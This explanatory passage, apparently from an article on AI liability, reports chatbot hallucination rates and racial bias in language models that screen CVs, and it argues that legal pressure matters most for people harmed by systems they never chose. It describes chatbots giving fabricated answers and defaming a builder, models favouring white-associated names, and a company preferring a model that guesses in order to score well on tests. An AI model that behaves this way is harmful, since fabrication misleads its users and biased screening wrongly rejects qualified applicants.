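The hallucination rate depends on the questions. The test of voting information found errors in about 14 percent of answers, while the models that Kalai and colleagues tested got up to 47 percent of much harder questions wrong. In 2025, broadcasters from 18 countries judged more than 3,000 chatbot answers about the news and found a significant problem in 45 percent and major inaccuracies in 20 percent.

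Chatbots have become more accurate even though courts have made almost no one pay damages for errors. In the BBC's part of the news study, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51 to 37 percent in about half a year. Competition is the most likely reason, since users who notice fabricated answers can switch to another chatbot. But users do not notice every error, and a company that competes on test scores may prefer a model that guesses.

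Published figures on bias are older and harder to compare. In 2024 researchers at the University of Washington had three language models match CVs to job descriptions, changing only the applicants' names. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85 percent of the tests. Those models are now out of date, and employers rarely publish what their own CV filters do.

Commercial pressure is also weaker against bias. An employer that pays for a hiring filter may be satisfied with it as long as the people it selects are good at their jobs. A qualified applicant whom the filter wrongly rejects is not the vendor's customer and cannot take her business elsewhere, and neither can a builder whom a chatbot calls a fraud. Legal pressure therefore matters most for people who never chose to use the system, since a developer already has some reason to give its paying users accurate answers,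 such as the right tax deadline.
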